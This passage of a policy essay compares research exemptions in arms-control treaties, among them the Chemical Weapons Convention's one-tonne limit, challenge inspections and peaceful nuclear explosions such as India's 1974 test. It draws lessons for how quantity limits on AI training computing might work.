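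No state is publicly known to have built an arsenal under the tonne allowance, and the known violations happened outside it. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin in 2017. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. The treaty's general rule about purpose already covered Novichoks, but members did not add them to Schedule 1 until 2019, and no laboratory had to declare them by name before then.

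Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member demanded one in the first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation in kind or the embarrassment of finding nothing. American law nevertheless lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security. The research exemption has therefore held up well partly because a state that wants a chemical arsenal can hide it more easily at an undeclared site than in a laboratory that inspectors visit.

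### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or release natural gas. The United States set off 27 in its Plowshare programme. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120, and used some of them to put out burning gas wells.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed for peaceful nuclear explosions without letting more states build the devices. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make them "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost, with the nuclear powers supplying and controlling the device, though no state ever received such an explosion. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had similarly proposed reserving dangerous work for one trusted body, but the treaty gave that role to the existing nuclear powers.

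India had argued in the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations for a right to its own peaceful nuclear explosions, and it refused to sign the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with American heavy water, on the condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. India maintained that it had met this condition. Canada had warned beforehand that it would not accept that interpretation, and it ended nuclear cooperation with India. The supplier countries then formed a group to tighten their export rules.

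Everyone could detect India's 1974 explosion, so the dispute was only about whether it was peaceful, as India claimed. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, admitted in 1997, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now." India tested weapons openly the next year. The peaceful label had some truth in 1974, since India did not build an arsenal straight away, but the explosion still showed its scientists that their design worked, as a weapon test would have.

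The superpowers faced the same problem when they agreed in 1974 to limit weapon tests to 150 kilotons, because a state could easily have evaded the limit by calling a larger explosion "peaceful." Their separate 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions therefore set the same limit for each one, so that mislabeling a weapon test would not allow a larger explosion. It also provided for observers at large groups of explosions.

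The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned "any other nuclear explosion" along with weapon tests. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the question, only by consensus and only if the explosions would bring no military benefit. Negotiators could drop the exemption easily because hardly anyone still wanted it. Gas from wells opened with nuclear blasts was radioactive and hard to sell, and conventional explosives did most of the digging without fallout.

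The treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Because the treaty bans nuclear explosions for any purpose, analysts did not have to determine what those tests were for. The weapons laboratories moved much of their research to supercomputers and to experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, neither of which the ban covers.

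### What made abuse visible

Outsiders could see different things in each case, and the gaps were in different places.

| Activity | Fixed quantity | Declared sites | Outside judge | What exposed the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research whaling | None | Permits and catches reported | The court, until Japan withdrew its consent | Japan's own reports |
| Germs for protection | None | None in the treaty | The Security Council, subject to veto | An accident and defectors |
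| Schedule 1 chemicals | One tonne | Yes, with inspections | The OPCW | Attacks with chemicals from outside the exemption |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | 150 kilotons, between the superpowers | Not needed to detect a blast | None for India in 1974 | The explosion, then a scientist's admission |

Reporting and binding judgment each did little without the other. The IWC knew how many whales each Japanese expedition killed, but for 23 years nobody asked a court to rule on whether the whaling qualified for the research exemption. When a court finally considered the question, the published figures were enough to decide the case. A court would have been less useful against Biopreparat, because there were no figures to examine.

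With the one-tonne limit, inspectors can avoid most arguments about purpose. A state with 1.2 tonnes of sarin is in breach even if it plans to use all of it to test gas masks. The limit hinders honest researchers who need more, but nobody has made a convincing case that protective research does. Whether an AI limit could hinder research as little depends on whether safety researchers need the largest models, and they still disagree about that.

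Quantity limits also suit some materials better than others. A state that holds a few kilograms of sarin has to manufacture any more it wants, and inspectors can watch the factory. But a laboratory can grow a stockpile of anthrax from one legal vial within weeks, which is one reason a tonne limit would have been much weaker for germs. AI is like sarin in that inspectors can measure the computing a training run uses, but like germs in that anyone who holds the finished model can copy it. A limit on training would therefore need separate rules on who may hold the model, much as the chemical convention restricts transfers as well as production.
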